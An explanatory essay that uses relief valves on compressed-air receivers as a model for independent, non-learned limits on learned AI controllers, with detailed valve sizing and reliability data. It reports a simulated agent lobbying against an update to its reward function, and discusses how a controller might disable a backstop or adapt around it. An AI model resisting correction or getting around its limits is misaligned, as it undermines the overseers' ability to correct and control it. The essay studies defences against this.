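# Relief valves in compressed-air systems as a model for non-learned limits on learned AI controllers

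## The compressed-air system, the learned controller and the argument that links them

A compressed-air system supplies air under pressure to tools and machines. A compressor pumps air into a steel tank called the receiver. A control loop, which consists of a sensor, a decision rule and an actuator, starts and stops the compressor to keep the pressure within a working range. The receiver also has a relief valve, which a spring holds shut during normal running. If the control loop fails and the pressure keeps rising, the pressure itself forces the valve open and the excess air escapes.

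Some researchers in AI safety take this arrangement as a model for limiting artificial intelligence. A modern AI system's behaviour comes largely from training, and its makers cannot predict everything it will do. A simple limit outside the system, such as a cap on the money, computing or time an AI agent can use, might still bound the consequences. Such a limit needs a backstop, which is an untrained device or program that enforces the limit whatever the controller does. The argument for backstops has six premises, which are easiest to understand through the example of a workshop compressor.

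### A workshop compressor and a stuck switch

The US Army manual *TM 5-4310-385-13* describes a small compressor for tools, tire inflation and general shop use. A two-horsepower electric motor drives the pump, which delivers 5 cubic feet (about 140 litres) of air a minute into a 20-gallon tank. The tank's maker rates it for pressures up to 200 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 14 bar, its maximum allowable working pressure. The tank stores compressed air, so the motor can stop while nobody draws any. *TM 5-4310-362-14*, the manual for a similar machine, explains that such a tank also damps the pressure fluctuations in air straight from the pump.

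A pressure switch controls the motor. It closes an electrical circuit when the tank falls to 160 psi, the cut-in pressure, and opens the circuit at 190 psi, the cut-out pressure. Quincy Compressor's *What Is an Air Compressor Pressure Switch?* lists its parts as a flexible diaphragm, a pair of metal contacts and some springs. Air from the tank pushes on the diaphragm, which pulls the contacts apart at the cut-out pressure. Tightening or loosening the springs changes both pressures. The switch does not have to carry the motor's current. In the machine described in *TM 5-4310-380-13*, the switch puts a voltage on a coil in a separate motor starter, and the coil closes a second set of contacts that feeds the motor. When the pressure switch opens, the coil loses its voltage and the motor stops.

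By a rough calculation, the workshop machine's tank goes from cut-in to cut-out pressure in a little over a minute if nobody draws air and the temperature stays constant. The tank holds 20 gallons, or about 2.7 cubic feet, so each minute of pumping adds nearly two tankfuls of air at atmospheric pressure and raises the tank pressure by about 27 psi.

If the contacts of the pressure switch have welded together, they stay closed when the tank reaches 190 psi and the diaphragm pulls, so the motor keeps running. About twenty seconds later the pressure reaches 200 psi, the set pressure at which the relief valve's maker has adjusted it to open. *TM 5-4310-385-13* gives this setting as fixed at the factory and non-adjustable. The valve opens and releases air into the workshop until somebody cuts the power. Without the valve, the tank would reach 240 psi a minute and a half later, a fifth above its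 rating, and the pressure would still be rising. *TM 5-4930-244-14*, another Army manual, warns that "without this device the tank could explode," referring to the relief valve on its own machine.

The weld could just as easily have formed in the motor starter while the pressure switch was working normally. A torn diaphragm could also have kept the switch's contacts closed. The valve responds to all these faults in the same way, because each raises the pressure in the tank and the valve responds only to pressure. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats overpressure as the major hazard of compressed air and includes the failure of automatic controls among its possible causes, along with blockages and nearby fires.

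Larger machines often have another safeguard between the pressure switch and the relief valve. *Air Pressure Relief Valve* (Sawochka-Dalton and Nolan, 2022), an article for the compressor maker Sullair, describes a high-pressure switch that should stop the compressor if the pressure passes the normal cut-out. The relief valve is set to open above that second switch's trip pressure and generally at or below the tank's rating. The equipment list for the workshop compressor has no second switch, so if the pressure switch's contacts weld shut, only the valve can keep the tank from bursting. The margin between normal running pressure and relief pressure varies by machine. In *TM 5-4310-352-14* the motor stops at 200 psi and two relief valves open at 210, while the machine in *TM 5-4930-244-14* stops compressing at 175 psi and has its relief valve set at 200. On any machine, the set pressure must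 never exceed the receiver's design pressure, according to Safe Work Australia's *Compressed Air and Air Receiver*, which adds that makers usually seal the valve against tampering.

### Two kinds of learned controller

A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training, can do the pressure switch's job. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a neural network to run groups of industrial compressors. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Trial and error on a real plant would be dangerous, so they trained the network in a simulation that calculated the tank pressure from the air pumped in and drawn out. The network's policy is the rule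 it has learned for choosing actions from readings.

The reward in this work was

R = −(C_energy + P_pressure + P_switching),

where C_energy is the cost of electricity and P_switching penalises turning fixed-speed compressors on and off too often. The pressure term is

P_pressure = α · max(0, p/p_ref − 1),

with p the tank pressure, p_ref the reference pressure and α a constant that the researchers tuned by trial. A pressure 5 percent above the reference therefore costs 0.05α. Nothing in the formula forbids any pressure. Excess pressure has a price, and the policy that earns the most reward is the one with the lowest total bill. The trained policy did well on these terms: it anticipated demand, kept within the system's limits in the researchers' evaluation, and used about 4 percent less energy than the controller installed in the plant.

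The other kind of learned controller is the language-model agent. A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program or placing an order, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the change from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and decide how to reach it. They warn that incomplete instructions can lead such agents to use methods and tools that nobody anticipated or authorised. Each step uses computing that somebody pays for, and an agent with the right permissions can also buy services, rent machines or start further agents, so the total cost depends on actions that nobody fixed beforehand.

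The compressor policy controls only a few settings, which determine which machines run and how fast. An agent may have hundreds of channels, where a channel is any route by which a controller can use a resource or affect the world. Limiting an agent is therefore a different problem from limiting the compressor policy, but both occupy the same place in the system as the pressure switch. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that facilities treat an agent that operates laboratory instruments as "a fallible operator" and pass each of its requests through controls that do not depend on the model's behaviour.

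### Why a learned controller resists inspection

A technician can check a pressure switch in a few minutes by closing the outlet, watching the gauge and listening for the motor to stop at 190 psi. The test also shows how the switch will behave at higher pressures. Pressure is the switch's only input, and more of it only pushes the diaphragm further in the same direction, so a switch that opens at 190 psi will not close again at 195. Someone who doubts the result can take the cover off and look at the contacts.

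The compressor policy has no such shortcut. Its inputs include the pressure, the state of each compressor and a forecast of demand. The network also has a memory, so the same readings can produce different actions depending on what came before. Bezold and colleagues name the "black-box nature" of these systems as one reason industry has been slow to adopt them, and they examined their policy in several ways. They checked whether its responses to hand-made situations, including extreme ones absent from the training data, made physical sense. They measured how much a small change in each input altered the action. They also used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides an output among the inputs that contributed to it. Pressure and the demand forecast dominated the policy's decisions. This is reassuring, but it is evidence only about the situations the researchers tried, and a neural network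 that responds well to one situation may not respond well to the next. Bezold and colleagues want more work on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses such a policy for safety-critical use.

The difficulty is greater still with language models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a large model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. By mid-2024 researchers could extract recognisable features, patterns of activity that correspond to some concept, from models with billions of parameters. Yet the survey still describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and expects that the gap may widen as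 models grow. Observing a model's behaviour does not close the gap either, since the model might behave well under test and differently afterwards.

A backstop is attractive because it can be used before this problem is solved. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, makes the general point that a model's wrong output need not cause physical harm if independent safeguards can constrain or stop its execution.

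### How the idea reached AI

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, explicitly took the idea of independent safety layers from the engineering of physical systems, where designers lower the risk of a bad outcome by combining several safety subsystems that fail in different ways. He designed a layer for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It lets people correct such an agent's goals after they have switched it on, by uploading a new reward function through a terminal.

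An agent that maximises reward may have an incentive to interfere with the upload. To remove it, Holtman adds a balancing term. When the reward function changes, the term gives the agent the value it expected under the old function minus the value it expects under the new one, so it gains nothing by hastening or delaying the change. He tried this in a simulated car factory whose owners decide partway through that they prefer electric cars to petrol ones. Without the term, the agent's best strategy was to divert resources to lobbying against the update. Adding the term eliminated the lobbying. In a second simulation, where the owners could also disable equipment by force, the agent again did some lobbying.

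Although this layer comes from engineering, it is part of the agent's own reward calculation and works by changing the agent's incentives, so it is not a backstop. Holtman's sketch of a physical installation is closer to a relief valve. He puts the agent's computer in a separate building with five metres of mostly empty space around it, and sensors alert human responders if anything enters. But the same sensors also feed a penalty into the agent's reward.

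The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announced *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, a more general attempt to apply safety engineering to AI. The white paper concerns "guardrails", a popular but loose name for controls on the risks of AI. The announcement suggests that this notion may be too simple, and proposes using safety engineering to find more specific and detailed ways to control risk, especially for general-purpose AI.

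The valve has since appeared in the literature in two different roles. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do useful work as its best remaining way to reach that goal, while one that had become dangerously capable would switch itself off. Capability would trigger the shutdown as pressure opens a relief valve. But the mechanism relies on the AI's own goal, so it depends on training having instilled that goal correctly.

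Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, stay closer to the original relief valve. They cite relief valves, which discharge at a threshold "regardless of root cause", as a precedent for fail-safes around AI agents. Their safeguard is the ordinary software that carries out an agent's actions. They assume nothing about the model and prove that, whatever actions of the permitted types it returns and in whatever order, the software lets through only those that satisfy a fixed policy. In their worked example, the policy confines file reading to one folder, restricts the agent to an approved list of tools and caps the number of steps. The proof covers a deployed agent only if the agent can affect the world only through the checked software. This is the no-bypass condition, which requires that the controller can affect the world only through the point that the backstop governs.

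### The argument in six premises

Let Q be the quantity that a backstop measures and L the limit on it. In the workshop, Q is tank pressure and L is 200 psi. For an AI agent, Q might be dollars spent, processor-hours or minutes of running time. If Q is dollars spent, the backstop might be a payment service that declines any charge that would push spending over the budget L.

1. Capacity: the backstop can hold Q at or below L against the worst the controller can do. "Worst" means the most that the controller's equipment and permissions allow, however unlikely. Sawochka-Dalton and Nolan size valves this way: a tank fed by compressors of 500 and 750 cubic feet a minute needs a valve that can pass at least 1,250. A spending cap must likewise stop charges as fast as the agent can run them up.

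2. Reliability: the backstop works when there is a demand, an occasion on which it is needed. Engineers express this as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work at such a moment.

3. Independence: the backstop does not fail for the controller's reasons. The relief valve takes no reading from the pressure switch, so a welded contact cannot mislead it. A payment service that relied on the agent's own tally of its spending would share the agent's mistakes.

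4. Inaccessibility: the controller cannot disable the backstop or adapt around it. Disabling includes changing the limit, as an agent could if it held the password to the budget settings. Adapting means finding behaviour that defeats the purpose of the limit while the backstop stays in working order.

5. Safe result: the backstop's action leaves the system safe. An open relief valve releases air into the room, and the tank survives. For an agent, the premise concerns the state of its unfinished work at the moment the money or the time runs out.

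6. Coverage: the harm must pass through the quantity the backstop measures, so that it cannot happen while Q stays at or below L. A tank that bursts from overpressure meets this condition. A tank with walls thinned by rust may burst below its rated pressure, and a valve set at that rating would stay shut.

The conclusion is that the limit holds whatever the controller has learned. Premises 1 to 4 imply that Q stays within L. Premises 5 and 6 connect that result to harm, since even a limit that held perfectly would be of little use if enforcing it caused the damage or if the damage came by another route.

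The premises that mention the controller concern how fast it can pump or spend, which parts it shares with the backstop, and which channels are open to it. No premise describes its goals or reasoning. Engineers can therefore investigate the premises about the controller by measuring flow rates and reading permission lists, without examining the inside of the neural network. Premise 2 holds only with some probability, so the conclusion does too. The backstop has far more chances to fail if the controller relies on it every day than if it does so once in ten years.

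## How a relief valve holds pressure below a limit

To satisfy the capacity premise, a relief valve must release air as fast as the compressor can pump it in, and do so before the pressure rises too far above the tank's rating. Whether a valve can do this depends on how it opens, how wide it opens and how fast air can enter the tank.

### The spring, the disc and the pop

Air from the receiver enters the valve through a short nozzle. A metal disc covers the nozzle's outer end, and a compressed spring presses the disc onto the rim. The air pushes the disc upwards with a force p · A₁, where p is the gauge pressure (the pressure above that of the surrounding atmosphere) and A₁ is the area of the disc that the nozzle exposes. The valve stays shut while

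p · A₁ < F,

where F is the force of the spring. A nozzle 7 millimetres across has an area of about 38 square millimetres, so air at 11 bar gauge pushes on the disc with about 42 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 kilograms. A spring that presses down with exactly that force gives the valve a set pressure of 11 bar. Turning a screw above the spring changes its compression and therefore the set pressure.

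A valve with only a spring and a flat disc would open slightly and then need much more pressure to open further, because a spring pushes back harder the more it shortens. Emerson's *Pressure relief valve engineering handbook* (2012) describes the usual remedy, which is to put the disc in a holder with a skirt wider than the nozzle. The space under the skirt is called the huddling chamber. When the disc lifts slightly, air rushes into this chamber and pushes on a larger area. The added upward force is greater than the added resistance of the spring, so the disc jumps up. A typical valve of this kind lifts more than half the required distance at the set pressure and is fully open at 10 percent above it. Valve makers call this a safety valve and reserve "relief valve" for a type that opens gradually, mostly on liquids, but the compressed-air trade commonly uses both names for the valve on a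 receiver.

The larger area also holds the valve open after the pressure has fallen back to the set pressure. Suppose that lifting the disc raises the spring's force by 10 percent, while the huddling chamber raises the effective area by 20 percent. The valve then closes only when the pressure has dropped to 1.1/1.2 of the set pressure, or about 92 percent. If it opened at 11 bar, it closes at about 10.1. The difference between the opening and closing pressures is the blowdown, which engineers usually express as a percentage of the set pressure. Emerson gives 7 to 10 percent as normal for a well-sized valve on gas. The safety valve on a truck's air brakes has a similar blowdown, opening at about 150 psi and closing at about 135, according to a manual from the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador.

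A technician can adjust the blowdown on some valves by turning a threaded ring around the nozzle. Raising the ring narrows the gap through which air leaves the chamber, so the valve pops more sharply but stays open longer and wastes more air. Lowering it shortens the blowdown but lets more air leak just before the valve pops. Other valves have no ring, and their blowdown can be 20 percent or more. On the workshop compressor described earlier, where the relief valve opens at 200 psi, a blowdown of 20 percent would take the tank down to 160 psi, the pressure at which the motor normally starts.

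### One moving part, powered by the pressure

A pressure switch needs a chain of mechanical and electrical parts to stop the motor. In a relief valve, the disc replaces that chain. It acts as the sensor because the tank's air presses directly on it. The balance between that pressure and the spring determines whether the disc moves, and its movement lets the air out. No signal passes between parts, so the valve can't fail because of a broken wire or a misread signal.

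The valve also needs no outside power, because the fluid in the vessel opens it. Emerson points out that electronic, pneumatic and hydraulic controls all depend on a supply of electricity or compressed air, so they may not work during a power failure, when a relief valve still has to. The pressure that threatens the tank also pushes on the valve's disc, so the force available to open the valve increases with the danger.

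Larger installations sometimes use a pilot-operated valve, in which the vessel's pressure holds the main valve shut until a small pilot valve releases it. This design has more parts, but the vessel's pressure still drives all of them. US rules on air receivers adopt the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME accepts pilot-operated valves, but for steam boilers it allows valves that rely on an external power source only in some circumstances, on one kind of steam generator.

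The disc is simple but can still fail, and inspectors do find valves stuck to their seats. If the valve moves freely, very little can go wrong between the rise in pressure and the release of air, though the valve may still release too little air to keep the pressure below the limit.

### The limit is above the set pressure

ISO's *Stationary air compressors* (1981) defines the set pressure as the pressure on the valve's inlet side when opening begins. The valve is not yet fully open at that point, and the pressure may keep rising for a while. Engineers call this rise above the set pressure the overpressure. A valve's rated capacity is its flow at a stated overpressure, so a flow figure in cubic metres per minute means little unless the pressure is also given.

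In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compressed Gas and Compressed Air Equipment* requires every air receiver to have at least one spring-loaded safety valve. Together, a receiver's valves must have enough capacity to keep the pressure from rising more than 10 percent above its maximum allowable working pressure. The Code's mine rules set the same margin.

The rule permits at most 12.1 bar in a receiver rated at 11 bar, and at most 220 psi in the 200 psi workshop tank, although that tank's valve opens at 200 psi. The limit L in the capacity premise must therefore be the higher figure. The tank can withstand this higher pressure because designers make it stronger than its rating requires. The set pressure can't serve as the limit because no spring-loaded valve can guarantee that pressure will stay at or below it.

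The permitted excess depends on the type of vessel, the number of valves and the cause of the overpressure. As Emerson summarises the ASME code, a boiler with a single valve may go only 3 percent above its rating. An ordinary pressure vessel may go 10 percent above with one valve, 16 percent with several valves that open at staggered pressures, and 21 percent if the cause is an external fire. A designer who wants more room can set the valve to open below the vessel's rating. If a single valve opens at 96 percent of the rating, the pressure can rise about 14 percent above that point before the vessel reaches the 10 percent limit.

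Small variations in manufacture also mean that a valve may open slightly above or below its marked pressure. For boiler valves with set pressures between 70 and 300 psi, the code allows a difference of up to 3 percent either way.

### Sizing a valve for the compressor's full output

To choose a valve, the designer needs to know how much air it may have to release. For a compressor, the designer usually assumes that it runs at full output and that no air leaves the receiver except through the valve. This is much simpler than listing the ways the control loop can fail, estimating the excess air from each and adding a margin. A control-loop fault, such as a stuck switch or starter, can keep the compressor running but cannot make it pump more than its full output, so a valve that can release that much air covers all such faults, including ones nobody has thought of.

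Official guidance follows this reasoning. The Hong Kong Labour Department's *A Guide to the Construction, Installation, Operation and Maintenance of Air Receivers* (2016) calls for a safety valve large enough to handle "any malfunction", or a failure of the gear that should stop the compressor from loading the tank. Atlas Copco's *Atlas Air Compressor User Manual* calls for a valve whose discharge capacity exceeds the compressor's air intake.

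The size of the receiver does not affect how much flow a relief valve must handle. In *Safety Valve For Air Receiver*, a thread on an engineers' forum, Luigi (2007) asked how to size the valve for an additional receiver in an existing plant. The first reply explained that the valve relieves the capacity of the compressor, whether the plant has one receiver or a hundred. For a reciprocating compressor, which pumps with pistons, the worst case would be continuing to run after someone had shut off the discharge pipe. Each receiver would normally get its own valve because the ASME code requires protection on every vessel, but the total flow to relieve would stay the same.

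This example shows how large such a valve has to be. A receiver has a volume of 1 cubic metre and is rated for 11 bar gauge. A compressor feeds it 5 cubic metres per minute of free air (air measured at atmospheric pressure, before compression). The working pressure is 8 bar, which is typical. Atlas Copco reports that most industrial facilities run at 7 to 8 bar, while most standard compressors can deliver air at up to 12 bar.

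The pressure switch sticks while the receiver is at 8 bar and nobody is drawing air. Each cubic metre of free air that enters the 1-cubic-metre receiver raises its pressure by about 1 bar, so the compressor must add 3 cubic metres to reach 11 bar. This takes about 36 seconds if the air in the receiver stays at a constant temperature, or about 26 seconds if none of the heat of compression escapes through the walls. At constant temperature, a 2-cubic-metre receiver would give the operators about 72 seconds, but it would need the same valve.

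The valve opens at 11 bar. To stop the pressure from passing 12.1 bar, it must release air as fast as the compressor supplies it. The compressor supplies five cubic metres of free air a minute, which weighs about 6 kilograms, so the valve must release about 0.1 kilograms a second.

Air leaving a high-pressure tank speeds up as it passes through the nozzle, but only to a point. Once the air at the narrowest part is moving at the speed of sound, the flow has reached its maximum for that opening and that tank pressure. Engineers call this choked flow. NASA gives the formula as

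ṁ = (A · p / √T) · √(γ/R) · ((γ + 1)/2)^(−(γ + 1)/(2(γ − 1))),

where ṁ is the mass flow, A the area of the narrowest part, and p and T the absolute pressure and temperature in the tank. Absolute pressure counts from a vacuum, so it is about 1 bar higher than gauge pressure. R is the gas constant for air, 287 joules per kilogram per kelvin, and γ is the ratio of air's two specific heats, 1.4. For air at 20 °C (293 kelvin) the formula shrinks to

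ṁ ≈ 0.00236 · A · p,

with the area in square metres and the pressure in pascals. At 12.1 bar gauge, the absolute pressure is about 13.1 bar, or 1.31 million pascals. Each square millimetre of opening then passes about 3.1 grams of air a second. The compressor's 100 grams a second need about 32 square millimetres, which is a circle 6.4 millimetres across.

That figure is for a perfect nozzle. Emerson states that a good gas valve commonly achieves 95 percent of the ideal flow in tests, and that the ASME code reduces this by 10 percent as a safety margin, giving a rated coefficient of 0.855. Dividing the ideal area by this coefficient gives about 38 square millimetres, or a diameter of just under 7 millimetres. An opening about as wide as a pencil can therefore vent the full output of a compressor that would otherwise raise the tank's pressure by 5 bar every minute. Air at 60 °C needs about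 7 percent more area, which is a good reason to choose the next standard size up.

The coefficient comes from flow tests. Under one of the code's procedures, the maker tests three valves in each of three sizes, and none of the nine results may differ from the average by more than 5 percent. The maker then checks the opening pressure of every valve it builds, but measures flow only on samples.

How the pressure changes after the valve opens depends on the valve's size. A valve with just enough area passes only about 92 percent of the compressor's output at 11 bar, even when fully open, so the pressure rises slowly to 12.1 bar and levels off. A larger valve releases air faster than the compressor supplies it. With a blowdown of 8 percent, it lowers the pressure to about 10.1 bar and closes. The compressor then takes about ten seconds to raise the pressure to 11 bar, the valve reopens, and the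 cycle repeats until someone stops the motor.

### The worst inflow must be finite and known

The example also shows what the capacity premise demands in general. Pressure rises whenever more air enters the receiver than leaves it. The flow through an open valve is proportional to the absolute pressure, so the pressure climbs until the outflow matches the inflow. For the valve in the example, the two are equal when

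p_abs = 13.1 · (q/5) bar,

where q is the inflow in cubic metres of free air a minute. An inflow of 5 gives 13.1 bar absolute, or 12.1 gauge. The premise holds if the largest possible q gives a pressure no higher than the limit. For this the largest inflow must be finite, because a sufficiently strong flow will overwhelm any valve, and the designer must know its value when choosing the valve.

A compressor on a fixed-speed electric motor takes in a fixed volume of air with each turn of the shaft, and the motor turns at a fixed rate. Together, these determine how much air the compressor takes in per minute. ISO requires the nameplate to include the compressor's highest continuous shaft speed, and notes that nameplates on machines above 20 kilowatts often show capacity as well.

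With other drives, the maximum inflow is less certain, because an engine can run too fast and a compressor that turns faster pumps more air. ISO therefore requires a speed governor or an overspeed trip on a variable-speed drive if dangerous overspeeding is a practical possibility. In such a plant, the relief valve's ability to hold pressure below the limit depends partly on the governor or trip, which keeps the inflow within the range the designer sized the valve for. HSE also counts overspeeding among the malfunctions that can lead to overpressure.

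A fire can also cause excess pressure, even with the compressor switched off. Heating a closed receiver at 8 bar from 20 °C to about 150 °C raises its pressure to 12.1 bar. Emerson gives a separate formula for gas-filled vessels in a fire, based on the vessel's surface area and wall temperature. Its general procedure is to consider every plausible cause of overpressure, calculate the flow each would require, and size the valve for the largest.

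The worst case used to choose a relief valve has to cover the kind of flow as well as its amount. Emerson gives the example of a vessel that holds liquid. A fire that boils the liquid into vapour may require the largest opening, while accidental overfilling would require a smaller one but send liquid through the valve. Some valves that work well on vapour work badly on liquid, so a designer who looked only at the larger flow could buy the wrong type.

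If the neural network that Bezold and colleagues trained replaced the pressure switch, the relief valve would need no more capacity, provided it was sized for the combined output of every compressor the network could start, each at top speed. The valve would be large enough even if the network ran them all at once with the outlets closed, which an ordinary controller might never do. The designer can easily calculate the combined output because a controller cannot create more compressors, whereas a software agent may be able to raise its own rate of spending.

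### Small openings, blocked outlets and bigger compressors

A valve can open at the right pressure and still be too small to protect the tank. If the installer fits a valve with a 5-millimetre nozzle to the receiver in the example, it opens at 11 bar as it should, and someone hearing it might assume the tank is safe. But the nozzle has only about half the necessary area, so the pressure would keep rising until outflow matched inflow at about 24 bar gauge, more than twice the tank's rating, if the compressor could reach that pressure.

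A narrow fitting can have much the same effect on a correctly sized valve. Sawochka-Dalton and Nolan warn against attaching a valve through a port smaller than its inlet. A long or crooked inlet pipe causes a different problem, which Emerson illustrates with a valve set to open at 100 psi and close at 93. While air is flowing, friction makes the pressure lower at the valve than in the tank. If the difference is 3 psi, the valve closes when the tank is at 96 psi and stays closed. If the difference is 10 psi, the valve closes when the tank is at 103 psi, which is above the set pressure, so it opens again at once. The disc then hammers against its seat. This fault, called chatter, reduces the valve's capacity and can wreck its internal parts. The recommended practice is to keep the pressure loss in the inlet pipe to no more than 3 percent of the set pressure.

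Conditions on the outlet side can also keep a valve from limiting pressure as intended. Many receivers release their air straight into the room, but some valves discharge into a pipe shared with other equipment. Emerson, in an article on such installations, compares pressure in that pipe to a second spring, because it pushes down on the disc and raises the opening pressure by the same amount. If the shared pipe is at 3 bar, a valve set at 11 bar opens at 14. Pressure that builds up in the pipe once air is flowing can also push an open disc back towards its seat. Some valves avoid most of these effects with a flexible metal bellows that shields the top of the disc. A bellows doesn't help if the outlet is completely blocked, since the disc may lift but the air has nowhere to go. A closed tap on the inlet side also prevents the valve from relieving pressure, and the US rules forbid a tap there.

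The guarantee can fail even if nobody touches the valve or its pipes. Suppose the factory expands and its owner replaces the compressor with one that delivers 7.5 cubic metres a minute. At the valve's rated capacity, the pressure would level off at 19.7 bar absolute, or 18.7 gauge. Because of the code's safety margin, the valve passes about a ninth more than its rating, but the pressure would still level off near 16.7 bar gauge, about one and a half times the receiver's rating. That margin is enough for a compressor delivering at most about 5.5 cubic metres a minute. If the new compressor's pressure switch sticks, the valve opens on time, but the pressure still passes 12.1 bar within half a minute.

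A routine test would not reveal the problem. A technician who raises the pressure slowly to 11 bar will hear the valve pop and may well record that it is in good order, because the test checks only the set pressure, not the flow. According to the reply to Luigi's question, a plant that adds compressors must also add relief capacity, with larger valves or more of them. Luigi had already seen that this is difficult in practice, because the supplier of a new compressor needs to know what is already installed. The figures are usually easy to find, since an ASME valve has its rated capacity on its nameplate, but somebody has to compare them with the new compressor's output before switching it on.

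## How often relief valves fail when needed

A correctly sized valve protects the receiver only if it opens. Engineers estimate the chance that it will stay shut when needed by testing valves that have spent years on working equipment.

### Demand and the chance of failure

Relief valves can fail in two ways. A valve that leaks or opens at normal working pressure wastes air but usually endangers nobody. A valve that is stuck shut does not open when the pressure is too high, which engineers class as a dangerous failure. A stuck valve is hard to notice until it needs to open, because a healthy valve is also closed in normal running.

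The probability of failure on demand, here the chance that the valve is stuck at such a moment, changes with time, since a valve that worked last year may have rusted since. Nobody knows when the control loop will fail, so engineers average the probability over the whole period between installation and the next test. Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg*, give the definition as

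PFD_avg = (1/T) · ∫₀ᵀ PFD(t) dt,

where T is the length of the period and PFD(t) is the chance that the valve is stuck at time t.

### Testing a valve until it opens

Someone has to put a valve under pressure to learn whether it still works. In a proof test, a technician takes the valve out of service, mounts it on a test stand and raises the inlet pressure until it opens. US rules on air receivers, as published in the eCFR, require such checks "frequently and at regular intervals" but don't specify an interval.

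Much of the public data comes from the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy facility in South Carolina that tests all its relief valves in one workshop. The mechanics check the outside of each valve for damage, corrosion and deposits, then test it without cleaning it, because cleaning could free a stuck disc and hide the fault. After the valve opens, they repeat the test three times if they can. The first result matters most because the valve would have been in that condition if it had been needed in service.

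The workshop divides the pressure at which a valve first opens by its set pressure to get a ratio, R. A valve with R above 1.1 is dismantled and repaired. It fails the test if R is 1.3 or more, and counts as stuck shut if R is 1.5 or more. For the valve in the earlier example, set at 11 bar, these thresholds are 12.1, 14.3 and 16.5 bar.

### Results from 1,447 used valves

Watson, Gross and Harris (2015), in *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements*, analysed the site's tests of 1,447 used valves between May 2003 and August 2014. The valves had been used on air, other gases, liquids and steam, and were tested on average nearly four years after installation. Most opened close to their set pressure, and the mean ratio of opening pressure to set pressure was 1.034. Twenty-nine valves, or 2 percent, opened at 1.3 times their set pressure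 or more, including 15, about 1 percent of the total, that opened at 1.5 times or more. The worst opened at 3.41 times its set pressure.

The failure rate depends on how much excess pressure counts as failure. If a valve's set pressure equals the receiver's rating, a ratio above 1.1 exceeds the 10 percent limit in the US rules, even though the tank would probably survive. Failures were much more common by that stricter standard. Up to January 2011, 9.5 percent of the valves reached a ratio of 1.1 or more, and from then until August 2014, 5.2 percent did.

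The fall of 4.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0) is unlikely to be due to chance. It was mainly among valves in air service, which made up about 52 percent of the poor performers in the earlier period and about 14 percent in the later one. Valves on steam, liquids and other gases showed no statistically significant improvement. The share of valves with a ratio of 1.3 or more also fell, from 2.3 to 1.2 percent, but so few valves failed this badly that the difference could be due to chance.

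### Corrosion and maintenance

Watson and colleagues attribute the improvement to changes in maintenance, most of them meant to prevent corrosion. In many valves a stainless-steel stem slides through carbon-steel washers at the ends of the spring. When moisture connects the two metals, a current flows between them and the carbon steel rusts, and the rust grips the stem. The mechanics found valves that still opened but that they thought would have seized within another year or two if nothing had moved them.

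The site began replacing carbon-steel washers with stainless ones. It encouraged the use of soft plastic caps on discharge pipes, to keep out rain, sand, insects and birds' nests, and better-sealed levers on outdoor valves. It also banned some models that had failed often. Because the site made several changes over the same years and had no comparison group, the data cannot show how much each one helped.

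In their 2014 study, Bukowski and colleagues examined 195 tests of small valves with stainless-steel seats and discs, at least one carbon-steel part and set pressures below 150 psi, a group especially prone to sticking. In 13 of the tests, the valve was stuck shut. They held the site responsible for seven of these failures. Four valves had stayed in service 11 to 15 months past their test dates, two were of an unsuitable design that corroded, and one stood outdoors without weather protection. The other six failures were beyond the site's reasonable control.

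Two of those six involved the same valve. It opened at 2.4 times its set pressure in 2004 and at 3.2 times in 2007, but both times the next three lifts were normal. The mechanics could have returned it to service under the rules, but its history worried them, so they took it apart and found that the factory had fitted the wrong spring.

The 195 valves had 13 failures in about 738 years of combined service, a rate of 1.8 percent per valve per year. Counting only the six failures that the site could not have prevented, the rate is 0.8 percent. A plant that relies on a manufacturer's ideal figure could therefore underestimate its real failure rate by a factor of two.

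### The share found stuck and the average

The 15 stuck valves at Savannah River were 1.04 percent of those tested. This figure overstates the average probability of failure on demand, because valves are tested at the end of their time in service, when they have had longest to deteriorate. A valve that stuck in its fourth year would have opened if needed in the first three.

The usual calculation assumes that working valves stick at a constant rate λ. For small probabilities the chance that a valve is stuck then grows in a straight line, PFD(t) ≈ λt, from zero at installation to λT at the test. The average is half the final value:

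PFD_avg ≈ λT/2.

On this assumption, 1.04 percent stuck at the end means an average of about 0.52 percent.

If valves stick at a higher rate as they age, the average is lower still. When the chance of being stuck grows as t^β, the average is the final value divided by β + 1, so β = 2 gives a third of the final value. Mitchell, Gross and Harris (2012), in *Estimated SIL Levels and Risk Comparisons for Relief Valves*, fitted a curve of this general type to 935 of the site's earlier tests, using the 1.3 threshold. For valves on air, gas and steam, the average was 0.60 percent, compared with 0.97 percent under a constant rate.

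They then asked how well a test stand predicts behaviour in the field. Of the 913 valves that passed, 25 opened at 1.15 to 1.3 times the set pressure, and the researchers assumed that half of these might have failed in a real emergency. On that assumption, about 1.4 percent of passes were misleading. Applying their correction raises the average from 0.60 percent to about 1.9 percent, or roughly 1 in 50. Most of that figure comes from the guess about the 25 borderline valves, so the true average may be well below it.

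Testing more often would lower the average but cost more. Mitchell and colleagues assumed one demand per century and an expected loss of $6 million if the valve failed. For air, gas and steam valves, waiting a year longer between tests saved $156 per valve per year in inspections and added $160 in risk, so the total cost barely changed.

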